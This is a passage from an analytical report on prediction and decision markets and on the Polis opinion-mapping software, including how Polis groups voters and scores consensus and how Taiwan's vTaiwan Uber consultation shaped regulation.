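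In January 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a numerical example of the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil in the United States before the 2028 presidential election. The oil would help the economy for years and help the Republicans, who hold the presidency, win the election.

| | Probability | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win | Chance that Republicans win |
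|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |

With or without oil, growth is 3 points higher under the Democrats. The Republicans' overall chance of winning is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6, and 0.225 of that comes from the case with oil. If the Republicans win, the probability that someone struck oil is therefore 0.225/0.6, or 37.5%. If the Democrats win, it is 0.025/0.4, or 6.25%. Traders who understand all this will set these prices:

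- **Growth if Republicans win:** 0.375 × 7% + 0.625 × 2% = 3.875%
- **Growth if Democrats win:** 0.0625 × 10% + 0.9375 × 5% = 5.3125%

The markets show a Democratic advantage of about 1.44 points, less than half the real one, even though every trader is right. They tilt the comparison towards the Republicans by about 1.56 points, so if the Democrats' real advantage were only one point, the Republicans would look better.

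Alexander's solution is to add a secondary market for each party, where people bet now on the first market's price the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil. The Republican price will be 7% with oil and 2% without it, so today's forecast of that price is 0.25 × 7% + 0.75 × 2% = 3.25%. The same calculation for the Democrats gives 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 5% = 6.25%. The gap between the parties is now the correct 3 points because both forecasts use the same 25% chance of oil.

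This works only for causes that traders know about by the day before the election. In Alexander's example, the economy is improving before the statistics show it. Voters who feel richer might favour the governing party, and growth would then look like that party's achievement. Prices on the eve of the election would contain this bias, and so would any forecast of those prices. Traders also have little reason to estimate growth carefully under a candidate who is almost certain to lose, since the organiser will probably refund their bets.

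Alexander also wondered whether the method would fail if one party handled booms better and the other handled slumps better. AI systems told him it wouldn't. They were right about the average effect, but the party that does better on average could still do worse after an oil discovery.

Dynomight proposed a different remedy in 2022, which is to make some decisions at random and let bets stand only in those cases. A coin toss carries no information about oil, so the difference in prices would then measure the effect of the decision. A company could choose between two versions of a web page this way, but a country can't choose its president at random.

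Randomness can also discourage manipulation. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse choice. Suppose a company will adopt whichever of two plans has the higher price. Plan A has an 80% chance of success and trades at 80 cents. Plan B has a 60% chance but trades at 40 cents. A trader who knows these odds can't make money on B while A is ahead, because the company will choose A and refund the bets on B. So the trader sells A down to 55 cents and buys B up to 60. The company adopts the worse plan, the trader's misleading bets against A are refunded, and the bets on B are profitable on average. Other informed traders, if there are any, could buy A back up. Choosing partly at random, so that every plan has some chance of selection, also means that misleading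 bets can lose money.

### Trials of decision markets

Optimism, a group of linked blockchain networks, compared a decision market with its usual grants council in 2025. Each had to choose five projects from the same list of 22 for grants of 100,000 of the group's tokens, according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. The grants were meant to increase the money that users deposit on the networks. Forecasters used play money to predict how much deposits in each project would grow over 84 days, and the five projects with the highest predictions won grants.

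The market and the council each picked five projects, and they agreed on two. The market's other three picks gained about $32.5 million more than the council's other three, mostly because of one project, Balancer & Beets. The council had ranked it sixth, one point short of its top five. The market also picked the worst performer on either list. Its forecasts for its five picks added up to a gain of about $239 million, but the projects gained about $31 million. The organisers suspected that play money made people careless about inflated predictions. They had removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters.

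A council member objected that the council was a poor control group because it had received little more than names on a spreadsheet instead of the detailed applications it normally assesses. The organisers replied that the council had been free to follow its usual process. Either way, the comparison doesn't show how the market would compare with a well-informed committee.

A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, found that projects' growth before the grants seemed to explain their growth afterwards. The market may therefore have picked projects that would have grown anyway, rather than those a grant would help most. The trial is still one of the few documented cases in which a market changed a decision, because three projects outside the council's top five won grants.

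On another blockchain, Solana, a group called MetaDAO lets start-ups make decisions through markets, passing a proposal only if traders expect it to raise the price of the start-up's token. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counted at least a dozen participating teams, but its *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* described adoption as limited.

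*Where are all the decision markets* attributes the slow progress partly to a lack of informed traders. Few outsiders know enough to judge a company's choice between two products, and the company would have to reveal its finances and plans to inform them. Traders who judge a proposal correctly can also still lose money when unrelated news moves the token price. The essay identifies two uses that have repeatedly attracted enough traders: collecting opinions, for example on which feature to build first, and building trust by allowing a decision to go ahead only if the market endorses it.

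### Markets inside companies

More than two dozen large organisations have tried internal prediction markets, but most used them only briefly, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021). Hewlett Packard's market seems to have ended when the company's collaboration with Caltech academics did. Google's first market stopped after its main advocates left the company. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) reported favourable accuracy results, but also noted that businesses and policymakers had been slow to use markets in decisions.

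At Siemens, an internal market correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the planning tools indicated it could still be met. But such a forecast doesn't give managers more programmers, and they may take the same steps to catch up with or without it. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that many corporate questions have this problem. Sales forecasts, for instance, don't necessarily help a company sell more.

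They also consider cost and office politics. They roughly estimate that Google paid $1.5 million in wages for time spent on its market, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. Hanson's explanation is that markets expose motives people would rather hide. For example, someone who volunteers to run a hiring committee may want to hire a useful ally, and a market on which candidate would be best for the company would get in the way. Another possibility is that markets improve decisions, but too little for anyone to notice before the trial ends.

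Yagudin and colleagues write that they are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. They also run a forecasting consultancy, which they mention among the alternatives, so they stood to gain from advising against internal markets. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by another forecasting practitioner, argues that forecasters emphasise office politics and ignorance partly because these explanations flatter them. Leaders enthusiastic about such projects often approach the author, who still generally advises against the projects.

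### The intelligence agencies

The US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020. It collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who competed for points instead of money. These forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, although the market's users could choose their questions and analysts usually can't. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

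Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals about obstacles to using market forecasts. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56%, ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy in 48%, and difficulty using the platforms in only 8%. No agency had the job of putting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for the market, then handed it back to the research agency IARPA, which decided running a finished system was outside its mission.

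One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another had not used the platforms in his work as an analyst, because he didn't know they were valuable and thought they were for bored colleagues without real jobs.

The percentages for each obstacle are only a rough guide. The researchers mainly asked how to make new forecasting projects last, not why this one had failed, and they sorted the answers into five explanations they had chosen in advance.

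Many interviewees thought such a project needs a powerful sponsor. One suggested that a few stories of forecasts changing a senior official's decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. The polling methods of the Good Judgment Project, which won IARPA's tournament, had even less uptake than the market. No interviewee knew of an attempt to use such polls in a finished report.

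The questions may have been part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over those more relevant to policy. Britain has a similar platform for its analysts, Cosmic Bazaar, but its results aren't public, and Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* considered it too early to judge the platform's impact.

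### Are the benefits late, or just hard to see?

Alexander had hoped since 2021 for large, legal markets on important events. Now that they exist, he writes in Astral Codex Ten, "I don't feel revolutionized." He offers four possible explanations:

- People haven't caught on yet. News stories about protests in Iran, for example, didn't mention that a market gave the country's leader a 20% chance of losing power within the month.
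- Probabilities may not matter much, because few people would act differently on a 20% chance than on a 40% one.
- Society may have improved without anyone noticing, with fewer commentators insisting that an uncertain outcome is obvious.
- The markets may ask the wrong questions. Many important disagreements concern the distant future, the effects of a policy, or outcomes that are hard to define.

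The second and fourth have the most support because they match what intelligence officials said and what Schwarz found when he sorted the markets. The first is becoming less convincing as coverage spreads. Kalshi now supplies probabilities to CNN and CNBC, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* describes new partnerships with firms of every size.

Schwarz still thinks wider coverage is the most likely route to a benefit. If newspapers quote market odds often enough, people may get used to discussing probabilities at work and eventually use them in decisions. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) makes a related argument that prices help people coordinate because everyone knows that everyone else can see them. But people can also coordinate around a bad forecast, and the paper warns that markets gain social credibility before their quality justifies it.

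Trading in the markets Schwarz considers useful hasn't grown since late 2024, which weakens the argument that benefits will come later. Over the same period the platforms grew enormously, with volume up fivefold in 2026 alone, according to *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* (Recht, 2026). Recht contrasts today's gambling with the hopes of the scholars who, in 2008, expected markets to improve business investment and government economic policy.

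Diffuse benefits are harder to rule out, because when someone makes a slightly better decision, there is no record of what they would otherwise have done. Researchers could still look for these benefits with experiments like the randomised trials of Wikipedia articles, which detected an influence on judges without asking the judges to report it. A news organisation could add market odds to a random half of its stories about a risk, then compare what readers of each version expect and how they prepare.

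## How Polis turns votes into a map of opinion

Prediction markets can't settle questions about values. Officials may first want to know what opinions people hold on these questions and where opposing camps agree. Polis, an open-source web application begun in 2012, collects this information by having people vote on short statements, many of which participants write themselves. It then groups participants who voted alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

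Organisers have used Polis in thousands of conversations connected to policymaking, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) obtained data from 271 conversations and studied 119 of them in detail, each with at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and about 10,400 votes, and ran for 11 days. The sample includes only conversations whose data Gelauff could find online, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119, so the study's figures may not hold for Polis as a whole.

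### Statements without replies

The organiser begins with a prompt and some seed statements, so that the first visitors have something to vote on. A participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also add statements of up to 140 characters. Under strict moderation, other people see a new statement only after a moderator approves it. Otherwise it appears immediately, and a moderator can remove it later. Organisers can also mark statements as facts about the voter, such as "I currently own a cat". The software ignores these when it groups voters, but they help organisers interpret the groups.

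Polis participants cannot reply to each other's statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the program's designers, explain in *Polis* that without threads it is harder for one person to drag a conversation off topic. The Taiwanese volunteers who first used Polis on a national scale also wanted to spend less time moderating long, nested arguments. But Moats and Tseng point out in *Sorting a Public* that people clarify their positions, and sometimes change them, by replying to each other. A Polis statement can include a reason, but nobody can ask its author what it means. Polis is therefore closer to aggregation than to deliberation, although participants help write the questions.

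The software also records an "agree" vote for the author of every statement, without asking. Gelauff tested whether authors do agree with their statements by predicting their views from their earlier votes. Authors would have been expected to reject 18.5% of the 6,980 participant statements for which a prediction was possible. Some of these predictions are surely wrong, and authors did on average lean towards their own statements more than towards other statements. But some people may submit a statement to see how others react to it.

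### Which statement comes next

Few people will vote on hundreds of statements, so Polis has to choose which ones each person sees. It draws the next statement at random, with chances in proportion to this priority:

**priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−n/5))]²**

*n* is the number of votes on the statement so far, *a* is roughly the share who agreed, and *p* is roughly the share who passed. *E* measures how far from the centre of the opinion map someone would be if their only vote were to agree with the statement, so it is large for statements that divide people. The last term helps new statements get noticed. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and then approaches 1.

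Small and colleagues wanted the formula to favour statements that either help to place people on the map or build consensus. It strongly favours statements that people agree with. Suppose ten people have voted on each of two statements that are equally far from the centre. If all ten agreed with the first and all ten disagreed with the second, *a* is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. The first is then 11², or 121, times as likely to come up next. With thirty votes on each, it would be 961 times as likely.

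Participants will spend more time on popular statements because they see them more often, so a conversation may look more harmonious than the full list of statements would suggest, although showing a statement more often doesn't raise its share of agreement. A city that wants to know which proposals nearly everyone opposes will collect fewer votes on them. If the first few people to see a new statement pass on it, it may rarely appear again, even if later participants would have found it important.

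Polis gave every statement the same chance until it introduced the formula in January 2018, and a programming fault had the same effect from March 2025 to July 2026. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff proposes, but does not carry out, a comparison of conversations from the faulty period with earlier ones, which could show how much the formula contributes to that share.

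### From votes to groups

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, writing 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each of the many empty cells with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed and 40 disagreed, everyone who hasn't voted on it gets 0.2. It normally leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes.

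With only two statements, one could plot each participant on a sheet of paper, using one axis for each statement. With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, too many to draw. Principal component analysis projects these points onto a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of their spread as possible. The first axis is the weighted combination of votes on which participants differ most. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

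Small and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2015 conversation about regulating Uber in Taiwan. The map's first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second captured 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Two people could therefore appear side by side on it while disagreeing about many of the statements.

People who cast few votes also end up near the centre, because Polis fills most of their row with averages. To correct this, it multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". This treatment works less well when people see the most divisive statements first, which the priority formula makes likely.

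Polis then groups participants on the map by k-means clustering. It places a set number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that best separates people, judging by how much closer they are to their own group than to the others. Polis changes the number of groups on the map only after a new number has scored best four times in a row, so that groups don't keep appearing and vanishing.

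This procedure always finds at least two groups, because its measure of separation can't be calculated for one. Gelauff could read the reported number of groups for 114 conversations, and it was two in 85 of them. Organisers and journalists often lead with this number as a finding about the public, but "opinion split into two camps" may reflect only the lowest number the software allows.

In the Uber conversation, Moats and Tseng saw one broad spectrum with two poles instead of two separate clusters. With help from a Polis data scientist, they found four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two by the third. Many statements drew support from both of the remaining groups. The organisers had asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi companies, and Moats and Tseng suggest that a yes-or-no question encourages people to split into two groups. But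 their charts show only agree votes, so a division that appeared mainly in disagree votes would not be visible.

### Groups that nobody can reproduce

When new votes arrive, Polis starts from its previous map and groups instead of recalculating everything from scratch. This saves computing time and keeps the map steady. But the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes and moderation decisions came in, and the exported data contain only the final state. Gelauff could not recover the published groups from the exported votes.

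Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, keeping Polis's limit of two to five. The recalculated number matched the published one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9.

| Number of groups | Published by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated from final votes (112) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 18% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |

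The recalculated numbers aren't necessarily better. But if two reasonable ways of analysing the same votes give different results in more than a third of conversations, an organiser shouldn't present the number of groups as a fact about the population.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to each step on more formal grounds. Filling in a missing vote attributes an opinion to someone who never expressed it. Principal component analysis is not designed for yes-or-no data. K-means keeps the total squared distance between people and their group's centre small, which can leave some people far from the centre of their own group. Grossi points to "fair clustering" methods that would protect them. He doesn't measure how much any of these changes would alter real results. The first objection applies only to the map, because the percentages in a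 Polis report come from votes people actually cast.

Repeated statements also distort the map, because ten nearly identical statements count ten times in the analysis. A topic that attracts many similar statements will therefore stretch the map along that topic. Small and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates become more common as a conversation grows and suggest showing people similar statements as they type.

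### The consensus score

Once it has groups, Polis scores each statement by the agreement it gets in every one of them. The designers call this group-aware consensus, and others call it group-informed consensus:

**consensus score = the product, over all groups, of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)**

Passes count as votes here, so they lower the score as much as disagreements do. The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a score of 50% and prevent one or two early votes from producing a score of 0% or 100%.

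Suppose group A has 100 members, group B has 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 73% | 91/102 × 21/52 ≈ 0.36 |
| Y | 70 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 71/102 × 36/52 ≈ 0.48 |

X has more support overall, but Y scores higher because it has a majority in both groups. Small and colleagues chose to multiply across groups to keep a larger group from outvoting minorities. Polis also lists statements typical of each group. Members of A are about 2.2 times as likely as members of B to agree with X (0.89 against 0.40), so X would be a candidate for A's list.

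A high score doesn't guarantee a majority in every group. With two large groups, a statement with 100% support in one and 50% in the other scores about 0.50, slightly more than a statement with 70% support in both, which scores 0.49. Scores also shrink as the number of groups grows, because each extra group multiplies the score by a number below 1, so a 0.4 in a conversation with five groups isn't comparable to a 0.4 in one with two.

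The ranking also depends on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. Suppose it divides A into two groups of 50. X has 45 supporters in each half, while Y has 50 in one and 20 in the other. X now scores about 0.32 and Y about 0.27, so X is ahead again, although nobody has changed a vote. Statements that almost everyone supports will usually stay near the top however the software groups people. But for statements with 60% or 70% support, which ones count as common ground could depend on the number of groups, which Gelauff found to be uncertain.

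### Bridging

Bridging means ranking content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the assumption behind it the "bridging hypothesis": a statement represents a population if people who are otherwise dissimilar endorse it. They find the same assumption in Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, and in Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and rate each other's. Polis and Community Notes infer the opposing sides from people's votes, while Remesh compares groups defined in advance, such as political parties.

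One simple measure of bridging is a statement's approval in the group that likes it least. Revel and Pénigaud show how badly this measure can fail. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, and 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another, the second counts as more "bridging", although most people in both parties don't approve of it.

In their more extreme example, all 100 Democrats approve one set of statements, all 100 Republicans approve another, and a single member of each party approves a third. The third set wins because its lowest approval in either party is 1%, compared with 0% for the other two, although only two of the 200 people support it. Polis's score avoids this result because of the added 1 and 2, which give the third set about 0.0004 and each party's favourites about 0.01. But in the first example it would still give the higher score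 to the statement that most people in both parties don't approve of (0.105 against 0.08, ignoring the added 1 and 2). A statement can therefore top a consensus list just because the others are worse, so readers need to see the percentages as well as the ranking.

### What participants see and what organisers decide

Most participants visit once. In Gelauff's data, the median first session lasted about four minutes, and under 9% of people were recorded coming back, although the software can count a returning visitor as new. The share of statements they saw depended on how many the conversation contained.

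| | Short list, which people could finish (48 conversations) | Open-ended list (64 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the median conversation | 85 | 208 |
| Votes by the median participant in the first session | 33 | 27 |
| Share of available statements they voted on | 93% | 15% |

In an open-ended conversation, averages fill most of a typical participant's row in the table. Someone who leaves on the first day also never votes on statements that arrive on the second, and Small and colleagues admit that early statements collect more votes for this reason. Gelauff suspects that people cast more votes on short lists because they like to finish. But organisers chose the type of conversation, so other differences between the conversations could explain the gap.

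Polis's designers wanted to move control of the agenda from the people running a consultation to those taking part, but organisers still have a lot of it. They wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting opened, which made up about 18% of the final list in the median conversation. In 61% of conversations, they added more later.

Seeds were also more divisive than what participants wrote. A majority agreed with 70% of the opening seeds, compared with 84% of participants' statements, and disagreement made up 29% of votes on seeds and 17% on participants' statements. This may be because organisers deliberately raise contested points, or because participants write things they expect others to like. Because the map depends on statements that divide people, the seeds probably influence it out of proportion to their number.

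Moderators have even more control over participants' statements. Across the conversations in the table, they rejected about 45% of some 37,000 submitted statements, although a few large conversations raise that figure. The median rejection rate per conversation was 14% for short lists and 30% for open-ended ones. Polis doesn't tell authors whether a moderator accepted their statement. Organisers can't edit statements, so to fix a badly worded one they have to reject it and post a new version themselves.

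Some evidence suggests that moderators weren't simply removing unpopular views. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with other statements in the same conversations. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them. The difference in disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. We would expect this pattern if moderators were removing unclear or irrelevant statements. The comparison doesn't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone could vote on them, as usually happens under strict moderation, which about half the conversations used.

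### Choosing a representative list instead

An official who reads only ten statements may want them to reflect the whole range of opinion, but neither consensus statements nor a list of the most popular ones does this. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, Polis's basic list of the best-supported statements contains only the first set. Polis addresses this with separate lists for each group, but those lists depend on how it clusters participants.

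Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, treat the problem as a committee election in which the statements are the candidates. Suppose 60 people approve one large set of statements, 40 approve another, and the report has room for ten. Under one rule, each person's first approved statement on the list counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and the list with the highest total wins. A seventh statement from the majority's set would add 60/7, or about 8.6, while a fourth from the minority's would add 40/4, or 10. The best list therefore has six statements from the majority's set and four from the minority's, in proportion to the size of each group. Grossi also describes a coverage rule, which only maximizes the number of people who approve at least one statement on the list, so a single statement from the minority's set would be enough.

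Neither rule requires sorting people into groups first. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* and later work develop versions that work when votes are missing, as any rule for Polis must.

A list of popular statements can include two that conflict. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) proposes a method for picking points of view that are both consistent and well supported, but a person or program must first record which statements attack which others. Polis, by contrast, does not analyze the text of the statements, which is why it worked in Chinese without modification.

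*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat 2024) compared all three approaches in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did. Random assignment makes this the best evidence against Polis's way of summarising a conversation. But the trial measured satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether officials who read the preferred summary would understand the public better.

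Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared a wider range of rules in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. They tested the rules on opinions about protest from Remesh, where 105 to 307 Americans had answered each question. One family of rules guarantees "justified representation". With 100 participants and a list of five opinions, this means that whenever 20 or more people all approve the same opinion, at least one of them approves something on the list. Hafid and colleagues also built a stricter rule that spreads participants evenly across the chosen opinions and avoids near-duplicates.

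On the two most contested questions, when the list was very short, these rules left the fewest people with no opinion on it that they approved of. The new rule did best with lists of two or three opinions. Picking the most approved opinions did no better than picking at random. Bridging was in between on representation, but it was the best at finding an opinion acceptable to every political group, which is what it optimises. With somewhat longer lists, a rule that selected only for variety could beat some of the justified-representation rules.

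No rule was best at everything, so the right choice depends on whether the reader wants common ground or a fair sample of views. Remesh predicted most of the votes in the comparison instead of collecting them, although the results held up on complete votes from an online British citizens' assembly. The bridging rule used people's stated political leanings, so the study doesn't test the groups Polis would have drawn.

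### What agreement between groups means

People on Polis agree to a particular wording. In the Uber conversation, both groups supported fair regulation and thought safety should come first, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough and whether its drivers were safer. Small and colleagues see such statements as common ground from which a policy can start. The statements could also be vague enough for each side to read differently. The votes don't show which is the case, and participants can't ask each other what they took a statement to mean, because Polis doesn't allow replies.

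The votes also don't show what people would give up to get something else they want. Someone can agree both that fares should fall and that drivers should earn more. Participants can't mark one statement as more important to them than another, and Small and colleagues advise against using Polis to rank options. They hoped to add a measure of importance.

Polis's designers also hoped that the map would change the participants. They hypothesised that people who saw their own group and its common ground with others, in real time, would make progress on deadlocked issues. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes its highest ambition as "fostering mutual understanding at scale", in the tradition of nonviolent communication. Small and colleagues conceded in 2021 that no study had examined how the different displays affect behaviour, and reported that the full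 map put some audiences off. Without a comparison between people who saw the map and people who didn't, we can't tell whether a consensus statement records agreement that existed before people took part.

Participants usually choose to take part, so agreement among them may not extend to everyone else. Revel and Pénigaud add that a public has no single collective will independent of the procedure used to measure it. They argue that results like these should guide further discussion but not bind anyone.

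Organisers can still check how much a result depends on the software. Polis exports the individual votes, so they can recalculate the consensus scores with two, three, four and five groups. They can then publish the statements that score near the top every time, along with the percentage of each group that agreed.

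## What governments did with online consultations

No one is obliged to act on a list of statements that every opinion group supports. For the list to take effect, officials have to turn it into rules, a minister or parliament has to approve them, and an agency has to enforce them. The most famous Polis consultation, on Uber in Taiwan, took four years and a change of government to go through these steps, and the outcome was less clear-cut than most retellings suggest.

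### Uber in Taiwan

The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process that grew out of the 2014 protests in which students occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade deal with China. That December Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister working on internet law, asked the volunteer programmers of the g0v ("gov zero") network to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. Barry (2016) writes in *vTaiwan* that she offered "binding consultation" in return, meaning the government would act on each point of consensus or explain why it couldn't yet.

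Uber had arrived in Taiwan in 2013, and its UberX service used private cars whose drivers needed no taxi licence. In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan ran a four-week Polis survey about it. More than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that participants split into a pro-Uber group and an anti-Uber group about twice as large.

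On 27 August 2015, officials, Uber and taxi companies discussed the results at a meeting that was broadcast live (transcript at archive.tw, 2015). Audrey Tang, a g0v volunteer who later became digital minister, presented six joint recommendations and said that some contradicted each other. Uber's representatives said that 80–90% of voters wanted new regulations, and argued that the existing rules for commercial vehicles didn't suit people who shared their own cars. The transport ministry's official argued that other countries were only then adopting rules like those Taiwan already had for taxis, and invited Uber to join the taxi industry. Uber and the ministry could both accept the survey's call for "fair" regulation because they understood the word differently.

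Tang later summarised the consensus as three demands on Uber, which were to pay taxes, display its registration and provide proof of insurance. By mid-2016, Barry reports, the government had also pledged to ratify four points:

- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis could operate through apps if they didn't undercut metered fares.
- Apps would have to show the car's and driver's identity, the estimated fare and customer ratings.
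- Operators would have to report each ride for tax.

Meanwhile, a court ruled in November 2015 that the ministry couldn't ban Uber outright, but a higher court reversed the ruling in February 2016, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). A new government under President Tsai Ing-wen took office that May. On 26 July the new premier said that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan's. Eight days later, Toh (2016) reported, Taiwan's Investment Commission said it was about to order Uber out of the country for misrepresenting its business. Tang told an interviewer that cancelling Uber's investment was one of three government tactics that were not part of the vTaiwan consensus.

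On 16 December 2016 Taiwan's legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000), the highest such fine in the world according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). In talks the following month, the government insisted that Uber pay local taxes, carry insurance and accept supervision. Uber suspended its service on 10 February 2017.

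It returned in April after a deal with the transport ministry. Drivers now had to work through car rental companies, pass a background check, and hold a professional licence and commercial insurance, according to *Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations* (2019), an interview study of 19 drivers. Some of those interviewed welcomed the rules because they made the job legal.

Two years later the ministry closed this route as well, with a new regulation, the "Uber clause", that barred Uber from offering taxi services through rental companies. Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments, though Uber was not a neutral judge of them. The rule took full effect on 1 December 2019, and Uber moved its service into the government's "multipurpose taxi" scheme. Taxis in the scheme can use app-based metering and upfront pricing, and they don't have to look like standard taxis.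 There had been about 12,000 Uber drivers, and the Taipei Times (2019) reported that 7,000 to 8,000 of them had obtained taxi permits by then, although many were still waiting for licence plates.

### What the vote can take credit for

The 2019 rules resemble the points agreed in 2015 and 2016. Uber's drivers are licensed and insured, and passengers can use an app to book a taxi that isn't yellow and see the price first. MIT Technology Review credits vTaiwan with leading the government to adopt regulations "along the lines vTaiwan had produced", but doesn't mention the fines or the suspension. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) uses the case as a model for aligning policy with what the public wants.

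But the government might have adopted similar rules without a vote. At the August 2015 meeting, the transport official said the ministry had already asked Uber whether it paid tax and whether it had registered as a transport business. He also said officials were already discussing a category of high-grade taxis. The consultation may have given these demands more weight, or helped them survive a change of government, but the record doesn't show how much.

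The measures that forced Uber to stop and renegotiate came from the Investment Commission, the transport ministry and the legislature, and were not among the agreed points. Tang conceded in a talk that for Uber "the vTaiwan existing process doesn’t work". The process had authority because every domestic stakeholder was in the room, so neither the press nor parliament could deny the consensus, but a foreign company could attend the meeting and then carry on as before.

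The most defensible claim for the consultation is that it helped set the terms of the dispute. It produced a short list of demands that people on both sides could support, and ministers were still making most of them in 2017. That would be a real contribution, though smaller than writing the law.

### Did 80% of the issues lead to action?

Articles about vTaiwan often say that 80% of its 26 issues, or about 21, led to "decisive government action". MIT Technology Review attributes the figure to vTaiwan's own website in August 2018, so the organisers did the counting. Neither that article nor later ones that repeat the figure define the phrase.

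The claim has also grown as people repeated it. When Noveck and a colleague interviewed Tang for archive.tw (2020), the colleague said they regularly cited "26 pieces of legislation". Tang replied that the number hadn't changed and that a few had moved from draft to law, which implies that others had not. *Online participation* (Li Vigni, 2026), which compares four political platforms, gives 28 cases with the same 80%, again from official figures.

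Officials, merchants and child-protection groups had been deadlocked for years over online alcohol sales when about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan in March 2016. They recommended limiting sales to certain companies, accepting only credit cards, and having buyers collect their orders from convenience stores. By late April the government had put these ideas into a bill and sent it to parliament. The new government then withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. The consultation therefore counts as a success only if sending a bill to parliament is decisive action, even when the rules don't change.

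Even with a strict definition, the 80% figure for vTaiwan would need a comparison. Jaclyn Tsai told an interviewer that she had brought the idea to g0v because she was already working on several bills. The government could refuse to put an issue on vTaiwan, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and those it accepted mostly concerned the digital economy. A rate of 80% would be impressive if ministers normally acted on 30% of the bills they were drafting, but not if they acted on 75%. A fair test would compare vTaiwan's issues with similar digital bills from the same years that went through the usual process.

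The number of people who took part in vTaiwan is uncertain. MIT Technology Review and *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* both put it at about 200,000, but People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* and Democracy Technologies give 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list.

### vTaiwan without a minister

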